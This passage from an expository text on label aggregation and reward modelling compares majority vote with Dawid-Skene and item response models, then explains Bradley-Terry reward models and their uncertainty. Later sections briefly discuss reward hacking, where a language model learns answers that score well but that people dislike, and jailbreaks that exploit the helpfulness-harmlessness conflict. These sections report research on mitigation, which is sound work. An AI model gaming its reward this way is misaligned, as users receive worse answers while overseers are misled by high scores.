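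A similar test is possible with real ratings if experts have supplied the answers, as in the comparison by Wullschleger and colleagues described earlier. The guessing parameters were the hardest to recover, so interpreting them for single items makes little sense.

### Predicting ratings the model has not seen

For the next check, we hide some of the ratings, fit the model to the rest and look at the probability it gives to each hidden rating. The usual score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. A hidden label with a predicted probability of 0.8 adds −0.22, and one with a predicted probability of 0.1 adds −2.30, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply.

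In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018), Paun, Carpenter and colleagues hid a fifth of each rater's labels at a time and tested how well different models predicted them. One of their four datasets asked which meaning a word had in its context, and nearly all its raters were over 95% accurate. If we convert the scores into the average probability a model gave each hidden label, the Dawid-Skene model, which has a separate error matrix for each rater, reached 0.89 on this dataset. A model with one error matrix for everybody reached 0.93, and the hierarchical version of Dawid-Skene reached 0.94. The separate matrices had overfitted, meaning that they reflected chance patterns in a few labels as well as raters' lasting habits. On a larger dataset whose raters differed more, separate matrices reached 0.61 and the shared one 0.55, and the hierarchical model again did best, with 0.62.

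The labels we hide for testing should match how we will use the model. Hiding single labels tests predictions for people whose other labels were used to fit the model. To test predictions for new people, we have to hide all of a person's labels. Neither test checks whether the inferred labels are true. If most raters call dolphins fish, the model that best predicts the ratings will predict that they say "fish".

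### Comparing simulated ratings with real ones

A model may predict better than the alternatives and still miss something important in the data. To check for this, we can use a posterior predictive check, which means simulating new datasets from the fitted model and seeing whether they resemble the real one.

Consider again the five raters who are each right 95% of the time on easy items and 65% of the time on hard ones. With 500 items of each kind, a model that gives each rater the same accuracy on all items would estimate that accuracy at about 82%. It would then predict the wrong pattern of votes:

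| Votes on a yes-or-no question | Expected in the real data | Expected in data from the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 448 items | 380 items |
| 4 to 1 | 282 items | 410 items |
| 3 to 2 | 270 items | 210 items |

Almost none of the simulated datasets would contain as many as 448 unanimous items. The share that contain at least that many is the posterior predictive p-value. A value near 0.5 means the real data look typical of the model, while a value near 0 or 1 means they don't.

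We have to choose which feature to compare. In this example, comparing the number of correct answers per rater would reveal no problem, because the model can adjust each rater's accuracy to fit. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) therefore counted the positive votes per item as well as per rater in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, a later version of their paper on difficulty. They compared seven models on the dentists' X-rays and on sentence pairs labelled by online workers.

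The Dawid-Skene model failed the check on the X-rays because it predicted too many on which the dentists were divided. Models that added item difficulty matched the real votes closely, but only if they kept separate accuracies for healthy and decayed teeth. With a single accuracy per dentist, they fit the votes and predicted left-out ratings much worse. A model with difficulty and discrimination made the best predictions, and adding a guessing parameter did not help.

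The same model also predicted best on the sentence pairs, and it came closer than Dawid-Skene to the real distribution of votes. Including item difficulty improved the model here, but none of the seven models did well on the check of the ratings. Han and colleagues point out that this dataset has many more raters, far fewer ratings from each, and more people who clicked carelessly.

### Testing the probabilities

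If we plan to use a model's probabilities, we need to know whether they are calibrated. Of the labels to which it assigns a probability of 80%, about 80% should be right. We can test this only on items with known answers. Those items should be a random sample, because any method will look good if experts check only the easy cases.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Suppose a method's labels are right 80% of the time. If it always states 80%, it scores

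0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16.

It scores 0.20 if it always claims to be certain, and also if it always states 60%, so too little confidence worsens the score here as much as too much.

The Brier score measures accuracy and calibration together, so a method can lower its score by getting more labels right even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated. To examine calibration alone, we can group the items by predicted probability and compare each group's average probability with the share of its labels that were right. The average gap is called the expected calibration error.

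Probabilities can also be useful without being exact. When Paun and colleagues left out the items about which a model was least confident, its accuracy on the remaining items rose, and this held for every model on all three datasets they tested. An expert with time to check a few hundred labels could therefore start with the least certain ones, even if the labels to which the model gives a 70% probability are correct 80% of the time.

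### When majority vote is already the best rule

Majority vote can give the same labels as a model. Suppose an odd number of raters make independent errors on a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally common. Each rater has a known accuracy p, which is above 50% and the same for both answers. The best rule is then the weighted vote described earlier, with weights of ln(p/(1 − p)). It always gives the same label as a majority vote unless some minority of the raters has more weight than the rest combined.

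With three raters, majority vote is therefore optimal as long as the best rater's odds of being right do not exceed the product of the other two raters' odds. A rater who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9, and two colleagues who are each right 75% of the time have odds of 3 each, so the product of their odds is also 9. We should let the colleagues outvote her if they are more accurate than this, and follow her alone if they are less accurate.

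The table shows how much the best weighting can gain. Each item gets raters at random from a pool in which half the people have the lower accuracy and half the higher one, so the average is 75% in both pools:

| Labels per item | Majority vote, either pool | Best weighting, raters at 70% and 80% | Best weighting, raters at 60% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 88.4% |
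| 5 | 89.6% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| 9 | 95.1% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

When raters' accuracies differ by only ten percentage points, knowing exactly who is better gains almost nothing. When they differ by thirty, it gains about four points with three or five labels per item and about three points with nine. A real model will usually gain less because it has to estimate the accuracies. If its estimates are poor, it can do worse than giving every rater an equal vote.

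### A few experts, or two kinds of expert

The paper *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* constructs one case that favours the Dawid-Skene model and one that favours majority voting. In the first, a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses at random between two labels. Suppose 100 people label every item and five of them are experts. The other 95 typically give one label a lead of about ten votes, which the five experts often can't overturn when that label is wrong, so the majority is right only about 70% of the time. For the majority's error rate to approach zero as raters are added, the number of experts has to grow faster than the square root of the number of raters. If it equals the square root, the majority's accuracy tends to 84%.

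With enough items, the Dawid-Skene model can find the experts, because experts always agree with each other while two coin-tossers agree only half the time. Its error rate then falls exponentially with the number of experts. But the model would also mistake raters who copy from each other for experts.

The opposite case is the earlier example of two types of item with specialists in each. Half the raters are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. If 100 of 10,000 items are rare, the common-item specialists are right 79.7% of the time overall and the rare-item specialists 50.3%, so the Dawid-Skene model gives the rare-item specialists almost no weight.

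With 20 raters, majority vote labels about 92% of both common and rare items correctly. The Dawid-Skene model gets 98% of the common items right but only about 62% of the rare ones. Its overall accuracy is higher because there are few rare items. With 100 raters, majority vote is also more accurate overall, with an error rate of about 0.05% compared with 0.4% for the model. The model would still mislabel nearly half the rare items however many raters we added. Overall accuracy can hide this kind of failure, so we should check the results separately for each kind of item that matters.

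### What happened on shared datasets

Paun and colleagues tested majority vote and six Bayesian models on four datasets for which experts had supplied answers. Three had ten labels per item and covered word meanings, the order of events, and textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). The fourth came from *Phrase Detectives*, an online game in which players say how expressions in a text refer to things. This dataset had a median of seven labels per item, and half of its 294 players had given 13 labels or fewer. The two models that include item difficulty could not be fitted to such sparse data.

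| Method | Word meanings | Order of events | Entailment | *Phrase Detectives* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 99% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| One error matrix for all raters | 99% | 94% | 89% | 87% |
| Item difficulty, no rater differences | 99% | 94% | 89% | – |
| Dawid-Skene | 99% | 94% | 92% | 94% |
| Hierarchical Dawid-Skene | 99% | 94% | 93% | 89% |
| MACE | 99% | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Rater differences and item difficulty | 99% | 94% | 93% | – |

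On two datasets, no model got noticeably more labels right than the majority vote. On the other two, only models that distinguish between raters did clearly better. A more complicated model that still treats all raters as equally accurate did slightly worse than the majority vote.

The hierarchical model did well on entailment but poorly on *Phrase Detectives*. A few good players contributed most of that game's labels, and many weaker players contributed the rest. Paun and colleagues suggest that a single average was wrong for both groups. Sorting raters into communities is meant to solve this problem.

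A model can also be more useful for assessing raters than for labelling items. Paun and colleagues estimated each player's accuracy from how often the player matched the inferred labels. Among 19 players known to be good, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy was 0.65 with majority-vote labels and 0.99 with labels from the Dawid-Skene model. A model may therefore help a project choose people for further work, even if it hardly changes the labels.

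### Are five labels per item enough?

Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, argue that earlier models beat simple methods only when items have three or fewer labels or raters are unreliable. Most real projects, they write, have at least five labels per item and mostly good raters, so majority vote is hard to beat. They compared majority vote with nine existing methods on 19 datasets.

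Their results support the general warning better than the threshold. Only one of the datasets has as few as three labels per item, and they did not test the effect of removing labels from the others. Seven of the nine models had a higher average accuracy than majority vote, although they write that most models do worse. Majority vote averaged 82.0%, Dawid-Skene 83.1% and the best existing method 83.5%. The gains varied so much between datasets that only one method, GLAD, was significantly better than majority vote at the 5% level in a one-sided test. GLAD took more than three hours on the largest dataset, which has 569,000 labels, while majority vote took 3.5 seconds.

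Models with a full error matrix did well where raters behaved very differently from one class to another, such as when they judged emotions in faces or looked for ducks in photographs. They did less well on music genres and on a large collection of tweets. Li and colleagues attribute this to having too few labels to estimate so many error rates, or to classes too rare for any rater's behaviour on them to be measured.

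Their own method gives each rater one weight, which is roughly the inverse of the rater's error rate after adding 15 or 30 imaginary labels. It matched the best existing method's average accuracy of 83.5% and beat majority vote more consistently. They chose the number of imaginary labels after seeing results on the same 19 datasets, which favours their method a little. Accuracy changed little above about ten imaginary labels but fell steeply below that, so the gain depended on not relying too much on error rates estimated from few labels.

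### Six datasets compared in 2026

A more recent test by Wullschleger and colleagues covers 15 kinds of easily confused animals (Dopanim), music genres, film reviews, textual entailment and two sets of small photographs. They report F1, which combines the share of a class's items that a method labels correctly with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. A perfect method scores 1. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of the raters' accuracies, in percentage points.

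| Dataset | Labels per item | Spread | Majority-vote accuracy | F1, majority vote | F1, best other method | F1, best item response model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim | 5.0 | 14.6 | 80.8% | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
| Music genres | 4.2 | 24.4 | 69.7% | 0.694 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Film reviews | 5.6 | 17.2 | 88.5% | 0.889 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Entailment | 10.0 | 12.4 | 89.3% | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
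| CIFAR-10H | 51.4 | 5.7 | 99.2% | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10N | 3.0 | 6.2 | 91.2% | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.915 |

Item response models had the highest F1 on four of the six datasets: Dopanim, film reviews, entailment and CIFAR-10N. Their lead over the next-best method was only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Finding the best of six item response models after seeing the experts' labels is also easier than choosing it beforehand.

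The gains over majority vote follow the spread of the raters' accuracies more closely than the number of labels. CIFAR-10N has only three labels per photograph, but its raters are about equally accurate, and the models hardly improved on the vote. Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than the vote, at 0.908. The largest gain was on music genres, where the raters' accuracies differed most. Six datasets are too few to establish a rule, and raters with few labels make the spread look larger than it is, but the pattern agrees with the earlier calculation for the two pools of raters.

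Difficult classes also affected which model worked best. On Dopanim, models with an error matrix for each rater reached about 0.845, while item response models that treated all wrong labels alike reached about 0.824. The researchers then replaced some raters' labels on this dataset with random ones. The models' advantage over majority vote grew as more raters had random labels. Dawid-Skene did better than the item response models when few raters had random labels and worse when many did.

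The Brier scores show a benefit that F1 does not. For datasets with more than two classes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all classes, so a wrong label given with certainty scores 2.

| Dataset | Majority label, treated as certain | Share of votes | Dawid-Skene | Item response model with error matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim | 0.374 | 0.303 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Music genres | 0.597 | 0.475 | 0.392 | 0.370 |
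| Film reviews | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.076 | 0.072 |
| Entailment | 0.083 | 0.103 | 0.066 | 0.058 |
| CIFAR-10H | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-10N | 0.177 | 0.164 | 0.171 | 0.133 |

On CIFAR-10N, the item response model barely changed the labels but lowered the Brier score by a quarter, because its probabilities better reflected which labels were doubtful. On entailment, the share of votes was a worse estimate of the probability that the majority label was right than treating that label as certain, because even a narrow majority can be very likely to be right, as with the wolf photograph.

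### Better labels don't always make a better classifier

Many projects collect labels to train a classifier, and better labels may not produce a better classifier. Wullschleger and colleagues trained classifiers on the same six datasets, with ten runs for each method. Some methods used labels from a majority vote or a model. Others estimated the raters' errors and trained the classifier at the same time. A third approach, called curriculum learning, used an item response model to estimate how hard each item was and trained the classifier only on items that were not too hard for it at that stage.

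No method was significantly better than training on majority labels in both F1 and calibration. AnnotMix had the highest average F1 but appeared to be poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-10N, for example, it raised F1 from 0.914 to 0.931 but also raised calibration error from 0.013 to 0.023. Only the simplest curriculum method improved both measures on average, and its gain in calibration could have been due to chance. The researchers did not tune each method's settings, and doing so might change the ranking.

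Better labels did not always improve the classifier. On entailment, it had an F1 of 0.677 when trained on the experts' own labels and 0.682 when trained on majority labels. With about 500 training examples, label quality did not limit its performance. On Dopanim, expert labels raised F1 from 0.798 to 0.909. The best curriculum method reached 0.825, about a quarter of that improvement.

Han and colleagues make a stronger case for training on probabilities. In a simulation, they estimated the 32 coefficients of a logistic regression from 1,024 examples. The errors were much smaller when they trained on the probability of each label than when they trained on the more probable label. Even drawing each label at random according to its probability worked better than always using the more probable one. But their probabilities were exactly right, because Han and colleagues generated them with the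 same kind of model they then fitted. A rating model only estimates probabilities, and the results on the six datasets suggest that much of the advantage can disappear.

### Choosing between a vote and a model

These results suggest five things to consider before fitting a model to category labels. The boundaries in the table are rough because few of the experiments varied one condition at a time.

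| Condition | Majority vote is probably enough | A model is more likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per item | So many that the majority is rarely in doubt, or only one, which leaves no agreement to learn from | About two to ten, if most raters have labelled dozens of items |
| Spread of rater skill | Raters' accuracies lie within about ten points of each other | A few experts work alongside people who guess or click carelessly |
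| Confusable classes | Mistakes are rare or scattered over all classes | Raters mix up particular classes, and each has labelled enough items from those classes |
| Correlated errors | Groups of raters share mistakes, and we don't know which groups or why | Hard items cause the shared mistakes, and the model includes difficulty |
| What we need | Only the labels | Probabilities, a list of doubtful items or estimates of the raters' accuracy |

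If most raters share a misunderstanding, neither method will work without some known answers.

When some conditions favour the model and others favour plain averaging, we can run both methods and ask an expert to judge only the items on which they disagree, preferably without seeing which method chose which label. Suppose the methods give different labels to 40 of 1,000 items with two classes, and the expert agrees with the model on 28 and with the majority on 12. The model's accuracy is then 1.6 percentage points higher across all 1,000 items. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

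## Training reward models on preferences that disagree

The datasets in the last comparison had at least three labels per item. Training a language model on people's preferences takes far more data, and Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues note in *ResponseRank* (2025) that each pair of answers is typically rated only once. A reward model has to generalise from these single comparisons because the language model keeps producing new answers that nobody has rated.

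Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. If raters preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, the Bradley-Terry model gives this choice a probability of σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), and training minimises the average of

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

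over all comparisons. If every answer had its own free score, the winner of a single comparison would get an infinite lead. The network avoids this because all answers share its weights. If people tend to prefer answers that admit doubt, for example, the network learns to reward admissions of doubt in new answers too.

Developers then use the rewards in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, the language model generates N answers and developers keep the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights so that answers with high rewards become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

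### Two ways to split fifty-fifty

Saravanan and colleagues' examples showed that an even vote may mean that everyone is indifferent or that half of the people firmly prefer each answer. In both cases, the loss is smallest when the two answers have equal rewards. The same is true if every pair has only one vote, because votes on similar pairs will still split evenly across the dataset.

Whether people are indifferent or divided matters when choosing an answer. If they are indifferent, either answer will do, but if half strongly prefer a crude joke and the other half a polite refusal, either choice serves half of them badly. It might then be better to ask the user or write a third answer.

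Less even splits have the same problem. A 60% share corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41 and a 90% share to 2.20, whether the minority is indifferent or strongly objects. Training on the majority label instead of the share also discards the size of the majority, because it pushes the difference up without limit whatever the share.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, a passing mood or the instructions for a particular batch. In one example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather read about other things than a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns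 to leave the grant out.

Suppose general advice is worth 1 to the 80% of users who are well off and 0 to the other 20%, while advice about the grant is worth 0 to the well-off users and 10 to the others. The grant advice has the higher average value, 2.0 against 0.8, but it loses 80% of comparisons.

With more than two answers, the reward model doesn't simply follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A:

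| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, and the fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A. Without C in the data, A would come first. The reward for an answer therefore depends on which other answers the developers included. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and each answer's reward can be set independently, so a real network will follow the rule only roughly.

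The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to rank B last, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted by least squares to scores of people's utilities instead converges to the average utility, so it would favour the grant advice. But the scores must mean the same thing to everyone, and people's scales often differ.

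They propose predicting a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of one number. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless, without giving the model each rater's criterion. The model identified the cases where the two goals conflict. Many jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests, exploit this conflict. When the researchers penalised answers with widely spread rewards, the reward model preferred the jailbroken answers much less often.

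### Rewards with a mean and a spread

The simplest such distribution is normal, with a mean r and a standard deviation s for each answer. The probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)).

This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each item. The spread combines disagreement between people with the noise in each person's judgements.

Two answers with equal means still split the vote evenly, whatever their spreads. We can learn the spreads only from comparisons with other answers. Suppose a divisive answer and a bland one both have a mean of 0, but the divisive one has a spread of 3 and the bland one 0.5. Against an answer with a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5, the divisive answer wins 26% of the time and the bland one 0.2%. But if raters see each answer only once, the network has to learn this pattern from answers that resemble each other.

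Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a further problem. If we multiply all means and spreads by the same positive number c, we get

(cr₁ − cr₂)/√(c²s₁² + c²s₂²) = (r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²),

so every preference probability stays the same. Adding a constant to all the means changes nothing either. No number of comparisons can therefore determine the unit in which the model measures rewards and spreads.

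They fix the unit with two anchor labels, which record whether an answer is above a low threshold τ₁ and whether it is above a high threshold τ₂. This amounts to calling each answer bad, normal or good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding values of Φ⁻¹(q), then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

With thresholds at −1 and 1, if 84% of people place an answer above the lower threshold and 16% place it above the upper one, the answer has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2. This is the ordered probit model with fixed thresholds, so it makes the same assumption about the normal curve as our film example.

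The experiments tell us less about people than the proof might suggest. The datasets had no such labels, so the researchers took scores from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek-V4, a language model, and cut them at two quantiles. The table shows how often reward models built on a small Llama model picked the better answer on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P:

| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
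|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, share of votes | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority label | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Normal rewards | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Normal rewards with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Without anchors, predicting a spread did not consistently improve results. The anchored model did better in three of the four columns, but only this model had learned from a stronger AI system's judgements. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to train the ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the same labels. The missing unit probably doesn't explain the weak results without anchors, because multiplying all means and spreads by c never changes which answer has the higher mean. Since each answer had one label from an AI system, the spread learned from the anchors partly reflects how hard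 that system's scores are to predict rather than how much people disagree.

### Raters who are less reliable

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from raters who choose carelessly or don't know the subject. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward difference by a factor for the rater:

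P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(k × (r₁ − r₂)).

If the rewards of two answers differ by 1, a rater with a k of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with a k of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A rater with a k of 0 is equally likely to pick either answer, and one with a negative k tends to pick the worse answer. The model predicts k from information about the rater, such as age or education. Part of the formula for k is fixed because otherwise we could double all the rewards and halve every k without changing any of the probabilities.

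The model alternates between improving the estimates of the rewards and those of the factors. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, φ, such as the numbers in a language model's last hidden layer. This makes it possible to calculate a 95% interval for each reward,

r̂ ± 1.96 × √(φᵀSφ/n),

where n is the number of comparisons and S describes the uncertainty in the weights, including what comes from not knowing the raters' factors. In 2,000 simulations, between 94.8% and 95.8% of the intervals for the weights contained the true values. But they were wide. With 600 comparisons they had an average length of 1.26, while the true values lay between 0.25 and 0.5.

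Liu and colleagues also test whether one answer has a higher reward than another. They add the variances of the two reward estimates, which assumes that the errors are independent when the answers come from different language models. But both estimates use the same weights, so much of the error cancels out when the answers are similar. In those cases, the test will miss real differences.

Giving each rater a single factor also assumes that all raters have the same taste and differ only in how reliably they follow it. Someone with the opposite taste would look unreliable or even hostile under this model, much as the two people who objected to the joke did under the Dawid-Skene model.

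### How strongly people prefer an answer

We could also ask raters how much better the chosen answer is. One simple approach is to multiply each comparison's loss by the strength of the preference. If three people slightly prefer A (weight 1 each) and one person strongly prefers B (weight 3), the fitted probability for A falls from 75% to 3/6, or 50%. The reward then depends on the total strength of the preferences on each side, which would help the students who need the grant. It also gives more influence to anyone who habitually calls their preferences strong.

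ResponseRank ranks comparisons from the strongest to the weakest preference and trains the reward differences to follow that order. It avoids comparing strengths between people, for example by ranking each rater's comparisons separately. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, with the comparisons as the items and their reward differences as the scores. An extra item with a score of 0 always comes last, which trains the reward model to give preferred answers higher rewards. With only one comparison in a ranking, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

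Kaufmann and colleagues tried three indicators of preference strength on MultiPref and repeated the training 30 times for each. Ordering pairs by how much their four raters agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Using the raters' own statements of a slight or clear preference raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.41). Using the time raters took to answer didn't help, perhaps because they also had to give reasons and judge several other qualities.

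When ResponseRank used agreement between raters to measure preference strength, it needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley-Terry on the same benchmark. It may not need fewer ratings overall, since measuring agreement takes several ratings per pair, and a project could use those ratings to label new pairs instead. Agreement is also low both when everyone is indifferent and when people split into two firm camps, so ResponseRank treats both preferences as weak. Asking raters how strong their preferences are could distinguish the two cases, but only if the training method keeps the individual replies.

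### Ten rewards for the same answer

None of this measures how far off a reward may be because the model has seen too few comparisons. Research papers often call this estimation uncertainty "epistemic" and the variation in people's judgements "aleatoric". If a thousand people have split evenly over a joke, we know its reward well and more votes would add little. People might agree completely about an answer to a legal question in a language missing from the training data, but the model's reward for it could still be far from their judgement.

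One way to see estimation uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) obtained ten rewards for each answer from models trained on about 50,000 comparisons. On each of four sets of benchmark prompts, the variance of the ten rewards averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. An answer whose reward was 2 higher than another's would win 88% of comparisons between them. The difference in reward between the better and the worse answer also varied considerably, so the spread was not only due to some models giving every answer a higher reward, which would be harmless.

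They describe the ten models as independently trained, but according to their appendix, the ten share one language model, which they trained first and then froze. Only the last layers differ, with 2,048 weights each. The variation between the models therefore leaves out any uncertainty in the shared part. It may also include differences that come from the last layers' starting values rather than from a lack of data, because those layers trained for only half a pass through the data.

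### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four common methods for estimating this uncertainty. Each method assigns a reward r and an uncertainty u to an answer, and forms an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β scales the width.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small networks | 20 networks with different starting weights | Only the small networks, which use a frozen language model's output |
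| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small adjustments to a language model | The adjustments, in all layers |
| Dropout | 20 random patterns of switched-off units before the last layer | The language model itself |
| Bayesian last layer | A normal approximation to the posterior of the last layer's weights | Only the last layer |

The dropout method has no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons and derives the reward from how much more likely an answer has become than it was before training. For the Bayesian last layer, let z be the numbers that the frozen language model produces for an answer. The uncertainty is

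u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all comparisons and λ is the strength of the prior. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty in the direction in which its two answers differ. An answer with features that few comparisons have tested therefore has a large u.

The study calls a prediction confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. It then combines the share of all pairs that are confident and right (CT), the share that are confident and wrong (CF), and the overall accuracy w into one score:

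CT/(w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF/((1 − w) + 0.2w).

Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs, 400 of them confidently, and makes 40 confident mistakes. Its score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36 = 0.37. With 80 confident mistakes, the score would be 0.25.

Two further measures assess calibration. The first is the expected calibration error of the predicted preference probabilities, and the second is how far the actual frequencies lie outside the predicted bounds. The second penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so a model could score perfectly by giving very wide ones.

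The researchers used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, to choose each method's settings, and tested the models on RewardBench. They repeated the training on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They started each method's training from either Qwen 3, a family of general language models, or versions of it already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

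The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that keep the language model frozen improved greatly when they started from a trained reward model. When they started from a general model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the language model to the task. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

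For the two sizes of the general model examined more closely, all methods had a calibration error below 0.1 and an error in the bounds below 0.01. In the full results, the bounds from the ensemble of small networks became much worse at 32 billion parameters.

These results are more useful for choosing a starting model than for choosing a method. β was 2 for two of the methods and 0.5 for the Bayesian last layer, so what counts as a confident prediction depends partly on the chosen width. When a method uses a frozen model, its intervals also omit any uncertainty about what that model learned from the 26 million earlier comparisons.

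### What the uncertainty is good for

Estimates of uncertainty can help researchers choose which comparisons to collect next. The obvious candidates are pairs whose reward difference is uncertain because few similar answers have been compared. Pairs with a predicted vote near 50% are a less sensible choice, since many of them will be divisive or evenly matched, and more votes would only confirm that. *RewardUQ* lists several projects that select comparisons by uncertainty, but it tests only the estimates, not whether using them reduces the number of ratings needed or improves a language model.

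Uncertainty estimates can also make best-of-N selection more cautious. Liu and colleagues pick the answer whose reward has the highest lower limit, instead of the answer with the highest estimated reward. Given one answer with a reward of 2.0 ± 1.5 and another with 1.8 ± 0.3, they would pick the second, because its lower limit is 1.5 and the first answer's is 0.5. They prove that the expected loss compared with the best available answer shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, if their model of the rewards and raters is correct.

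Fang and colleagues similarly used the spread to rank answers by a low quantile of the reward, such as r − 1.28s for the 10% quantile. This led to better answers than using higher quantiles. Their rule avoids answers that some people would probably dislike, whereas Liu and colleagues' rule avoids answers about which the model has too little information. A developer who wants a chatbot with a distinctive style may want to avoid only the second kind of answer.

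Caution matters most in reinforcement learning, where the language model can learn to write answers that score well but people wouldn't like. This is called reward hacking. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tried to delay it with PURM, which also gives each reward a mean and a spread. PURM averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the reward distributions of the two answers being compared. The scaling proof doesn't apply exactly to PURM because the logistic function fixes a unit, but when the spreads are large, the data hardly determine the scale of the means and spreads.

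During reinforcement learning, PURM subtracts a multiple of an answer's uncertainty from its reward. Sun and colleagues define this uncertainty as the average overlap between the answer's reward distribution and those of up to 10,000 earlier answers. They judged the results with a second reward model, trained on a separate half of the comparisons. This second model's scores began to fall after about 1,500 training steps with ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards, but with PURM they rose until about step 3,000 and reached a higher peak.

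This is encouraging, but the second reward model may share the first one's weaknesses, and no people judged the answers. The measure of uncertainty is also odd, because it is low for answers with unusually high rewards, which are the kind that reward hacking produces. This happens because the measure depends on the overlap between two distributions, which shrinks as their means move apart. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 when the means are equal and 0.14 when they are 4 apart.

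Fang and colleagues also found that the type of reward affected reward hacking. With rewards trained on majority labels, or with normal rewards without anchors, the language model's scores from a larger reward model soon fell. With normal rewards and anchors, the scores stayed high throughout.

Banerjee and colleagues keep the reward as it is but increase the penalty for moving away from the original language model when the reward is uncertain. For each answer, they maximise

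r − v × ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where v is the variance of the reward and π and π₀ are the probabilities of the answer under the new and the original model. The ordinary method sets v to 1. They trained 80 models with each method in seven settings and counted how often the result was worse than the original model. With GPT-2, a small language model, and the ten rewards described above, this share fell from 29% to 5%. The average reward didn't change significantly in any of the settings.

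The paper reports a significantly lower risk in all seven settings, but three of the reductions could easily be due to chance. One was from 48% to 41% and two were from 29% to 24%, and with 80 models per method, a standard test gives p-values of about 0.2 for these. The variance of the ten rewards is usually well above 1, so the new method applies a stronger penalty overall. Some of the benefit may therefore come from changing the language model less, and a fair test would give the ordinary method an equally strong penalty. In the other six settings, an AI system guessed the range of scores that a diverse population would give, so v measured expected disagreement rather than a lack of data.

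### When only the order matters

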